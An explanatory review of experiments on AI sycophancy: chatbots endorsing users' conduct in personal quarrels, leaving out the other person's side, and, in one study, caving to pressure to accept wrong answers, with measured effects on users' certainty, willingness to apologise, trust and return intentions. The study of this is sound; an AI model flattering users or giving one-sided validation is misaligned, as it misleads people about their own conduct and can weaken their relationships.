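Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to leave their sister off the guest list for a small birthday party. The chatbot has no statistics about the quarrel to select from and knows only what the user has told it. The user wants a judgement, and "you did nothing wrong" gives them one by approving of what they did. If validation strongly affects people's opinions anywhere, it should do so in conversations like this.

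Chatbots give this kind of approval more freely than people do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared advice from 11 language models with advice from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit replies. Among replies to general personal questions that took a clear position, 87% of the models' replies and 39% of the human ones endorsed the user's actions. But most replies took no clear position. Based on counts in an earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), about 25% of all the models' replies and 12% of all the human ones explicitly endorsed the user's actions.

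### Three experiments on being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of approval in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Two used written scenarios based on four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case the forum had decided against the person who posted, but GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants imagined being that person and read one reply, which told them they were either in the right or in the wrong. One of these experiments also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants thought an AI or a human had written it.

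In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", or as the opposite. The approving version was realistic, in that the standard GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed people's actions at similar rates when given the same conversations. However, both models could see the earlier replies and may have continued in the same way.

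The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Scenarios, tone varied | Scenarios, source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
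| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences are significant, and some are large. In the live chats, people's belief that they had been in the right averaged a little over 4 after disapproval and a little over 5 after approval. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference would be about 17 points, more than three times the gap in extremity between the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots in Rathje's gun-control experiment. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ. The researchers also chose types of conflict in which either side could have a case, and people probably change their minds more easily about those than about a clear wrong.

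Approval also affected what people wrote. In messages to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Stanford University's (2026) summary that users became "less empathetic" slightly overstates the findings. The experiments measured willingness to apologise and make amends, which can fall because someone feels innocent or because they care less about the other person.

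The main weakness is that the comparison group received disapproving replies, which may have lowered people's confidence. Nobody rated their own behaviour before the chat, which would have helped to show whether this happened. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because they found that people often read neutral replies as implicit approval. If so, a neutral chatbot might leave people feeling almost as justified as an approving one, and most of the measured gap would then come from the disapproval.

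### Keeping the verdict and changing the tone

The experiment that varied tone is the most useful for finding out what kind of validation matters. Its two-by-two design, with 804 people, varied whether the reply's verdict was favourable or unfavourable and whether its style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like.

The preprint includes all four replies to one scenario, in which the user has told family members about a pregnancy while visiting a brother whose wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The neutral reply with a favourable verdict says the user is not in the wrong and was thoughtful about the sister-in-law's loss. The warm version makes the same points but opens with "Hey there". The neutral reply with an unfavourable verdict calls the user's actions "poorly thought out". The warm version also says the user was wrong, but in the tone of an honest friend, and ends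 with a heart.

The coefficients in the preprint allow a calculation of what tone did under each verdict.

| Change in rating from a warm tone | Unfavourable verdict | Favourable verdict | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +0.15 | +0.08 | +0.1 |
| Willingness to repair | +0.12 | −0.09 | 0.0 |

By a rough calculation, the interval around the average effect of a warm tone is about −0.1 to 0.3 for feeling in the right and −0.2 to 0.2 for willingness to repair. Averaged over both tones, the verdict raised the first rating by 2.04 and lowered the second by 1.45. Even at the top of its range, the effect of a warm tone is about a sixth of the verdict's. This null result is therefore more informative than many in research on sycophancy, which are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion.

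Participants' trust ratings suggest that they noticed the tone, which makes the result more informative than if they had barely noticed it, as seems to have happened with Sun and Wang's compliments. According to the preprint, a warm tone raised trust in the AI's integrity by 0.41 points when the verdict was unfavourable and lowered it by 0.22 when the verdict was favourable. (The *Science* article gives a slightly smaller interaction for this outcome, −0.57 instead of −0.63. The preprint reports −0.57 for willingness to use the AI again, so one of the two versions may contain an error.) Sun and Wang similarly found that compliments made their one-sided chatbot seem less authentic. People may become suspicious of an adviser who is both friendly and on their side.

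Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an AI's style is unlikely to fix the problem. That seems right for tone, but it doesn't follow for compliments. The machine-like reply about the pregnancy still calls the user thoughtful and says they shouldn't feel guilty. The experiment didn't test removing those sentences while keeping the verdict.

### Warmth, endorsement and silence

In a conversation about a quarrel, "validation" can mean three things. Warmth is a friendly and sympathetic manner. Endorsement is judging that the user acted well. Silence is leaving out the other person's side, which can make users feel supported simply because nothing in the reply counts against them.

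The tone experiment and the live chats both provide evidence against warmth as the explanation for the effect on people's judgements. In the live chats, the researchers told both chatbots to be polite, respectful and empathic. They also told both not to suggest any action unless the user asked about one, so the disapproving chatbot wasn't simply telling everyone to apologise.

Endorsement is much harder to separate from silence about the other person. GPT-4o coded each reply in the live chats for whether it mentioned the other person and whether it considered their perspective, for example by explaining why they might have felt hurt. Two experts who checked samples of 100 replies agreed with the coding 85% to 94% of the time. The approving chatbot considered the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies. The disapproving chatbot did so much more often and was also significantly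 more likely to mention the other person.

In a quarrel, the other person's reasons are the main evidence against the user, so leaving them out is one-sided. The approving chatbot therefore differed from the disapproving one in both validation and choice of facts, which experimenters try to separate. Some of what looks like the strongest evidence for the effect of validation may instead be evidence for the effect of selected facts.

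This confound is natural, because a model that has to treat someone's behaviour as unjustified will usually explain whom it hurt, while one that has to treat it as justified has little reason to. Cheng and colleagues treat the difference as an exploratory finding and a possible mechanism, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

The pregnancy scenario is weak evidence that silence about the other person is not the whole explanation. The favourable reply mentions the sister-in-law's recent loss and says it was normal for her to be upset, so both verdicts came with some account of her feelings. Yet the verdict had about twice as large an effect in the scenarios as in the live chats. This is one scenario out of four, though, and people may change their minds more easily about an imaginary quarrel than about their own.

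A further experiment could cross endorsement with silence. For the birthday party, the four replies might be:

| | Silent about the sister | Gives the sister's side |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable verdict | "You were right. It was your birthday, and you wanted a small party." | "You were right. But your sister probably felt that your friends matter more to you than she does." |
| Unfavourable verdict | "You were wrong. One more guest would have made no difference." | "You were wrong. Your sister probably felt that your friends matter more to you than she does." |

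If endorsement is responsible, people should feel about equally justified after both replies in the top row. If leaving out the sister's side is responsible, including it should lower their confidence whatever the verdict. Two replies without a verdict, one with the sister's side and one without, would provide the missing neutral comparison.

Ibrahim and colleagues made part of this comparison by having 1,099 people discuss conflict scenarios with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI had not led people to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. An experiment this size would probably have detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect on how right people felt in Cheng's live chats was about 0.6. The two studies measured different outcomes, and someone can feel more justified without blaming the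 other person more. Still, the result supports the suspicion that disapproval accounts for a good part of Cheng's gap.

In the scenario experiment that varied the source, the effect of approval on people's judgements did not depend significantly on whether they thought a human or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the supposed human more, by 0.56 points for ability and 1.09 for integrity. If people treated approval only as an expert's verdict, it should have had more effect when they trusted the source more. The result is evidence against that idea, though the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about half a point.

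However, people who thought the adviser was more objective responded more strongly to its approval. The researchers didn't assign these ratings at random, though, so people may have called the adviser objective because its reply had convinced them.

### How approval could matter by bringing people back

Approval could be important even if it had no direct effect on anyone's opinion. If a user has n conversations and each changes their opinion by e points, the total change is

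T = n × e.

Suppose a chatbot's one-sided facts harden an opinion by 2 points per conversation, and adding praise doesn't change that amount. Without praise, people have 10 conversations, for a total of 20 points. If praise brings them back for three more, the total rises to 26. Praise is responsible for the extra 6 points, but an experiment on single conversations would show no effect.

The direction of this indirect effect depends on how the conversations affect people. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot made people's choices more moderate overall. If praise brought people back to a chatbot like that, it would lead to more moderation.

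The formula also assumes that the thirteenth conversation does as much as the first. Suppose instead that an opinion can harden by at most 10 points, and that each conversation covers a fifth of the remaining distance. The first conversation still adds 2 points, but

T = 10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ),

which is 8.9 points after 10 conversations and 9.5 after 13. Now 30% more conversations add only 6% to the total.

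The indirect route works only if approval makes people want to return, they then have more conversations, and the extra conversations add to the effect. Researchers have good evidence only for the first of these.

### Wanting to return

In Cheng's experiments, people who received approval from an AI rated their willingness to use it again about 13% higher than people whose AI told them they were wrong. The higher rating doesn't necessarily mean they would have 13% more conversations. People may also have been avoiding criticism more than seeking approval, and the same doubt applies to people's enjoyment of sycophantic political chatbots.

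Ibrahim and colleagues reduced that doubt by adding a neutral option. They had 500 people talk briefly about a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, all unlabelled and in random order. Each person then chose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. The published test statistic implies that the other two got 25.0% and 20.4%, so people preferred approval to neutrality by at least two to one. Those who chose the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

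Warmth seems to add little to this appeal. According to the preprint, a warm tone raised willingness to return by 0.23 points when the verdict was unfavourable and lowered it by 0.34 when the verdict was favourable, so the average effect is close to zero. People seem to want to come back for the endorsement, or for the feeling that someone understands them.

There also seems to be a limit to how much approval helps. In an experiment for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model, two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version below the ordinary one by 0.78 points for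 respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

The ordinary model was already quite agreeable, so people may have been getting all the approval they wanted. Developers may gain nothing from extra flattery, but they could lose users if their chatbot is accurate. When simulated users repeatedly pressed the models to accept wrong answers, the objective version answered 81.9% of questions correctly at the end, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

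The researchers acknowledge that their experiment didn't vary warmth and agreement separately, so a chatbot that disagreed just as often, but more kindly, might close much of the gap. People's approval of a chatbot was also a poor measure of its influence on them. They changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions of the chatbot.

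### Returning, and whether the effects add up

There is much less evidence about what people do than about what they say they want. In the policy discussions, people exchanged an average of 3.57 messages with the objective chatbot, which they liked least, and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one. The difference isn't significant, and there is no sign that approval kept people talking. However, the researchers required some exchanges and allowed at most seven, which left little room for a difference to appear.

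The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues could not measure how often people chose to return, because the researchers fixed the number of conversations at 12. The closest measure is the dropout rate. Of those assigned to an AI, 15.7% did not complete all the sessions, and the rate did not differ significantly between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions. This is only weak evidence against the indirect route, because people earned a $10 bonus for finishing. Someone who would otherwise have abandoned a challenging chatbot may have kept using it for the money.

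The same experiment provides better evidence about whether effects build up. Researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the three AIs or to no AI. Those with an AI talked to it every other day about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic AI, and the increase was steeper than with the neutral one. But their certainty about their own views stayed flat or declined slightly over the sessions.

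The sycophantic AI didn't significantly inflate people's view of themselves either. Compared with the neutral AI, it raised their ratings of themselves relative to the average person by only 0.06 standard deviations, and it made no detectable difference to their intellectual humility. Rathje and colleagues had found inflated self-ratings after a single political chat. Either that effect doesn't last or build up, or it depends on which AI is used for comparison.

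The sycophantic AI did change whom people wanted to ask. People usually preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a quick change that levelled off than a steady accumulation. In the researchers' analysis, feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the difference, and certainty did not account for it. The researchers didn't randomly assign how understood people felt, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

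To test the whole indirect route, researchers would give people a chatbot for several months and let them decide when to use it. They would randomly assign how approving the chatbot was, keep its choice of facts the same, record every visit and measure opinions at the end. A second group would use the same chatbots on a fixed schedule. If approval hardened opinions only among people who decided when to use the chatbot, its effect would have to come from the extra visits.

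Such an experiment should also record conversations with other people, because approval could reduce how often people hear a different view, such as a friend telling them they were in the wrong. In another of Ibrahim's experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who had talked with the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (by 0.18). In the three-week experiment, people with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but they spent about as much time with others.
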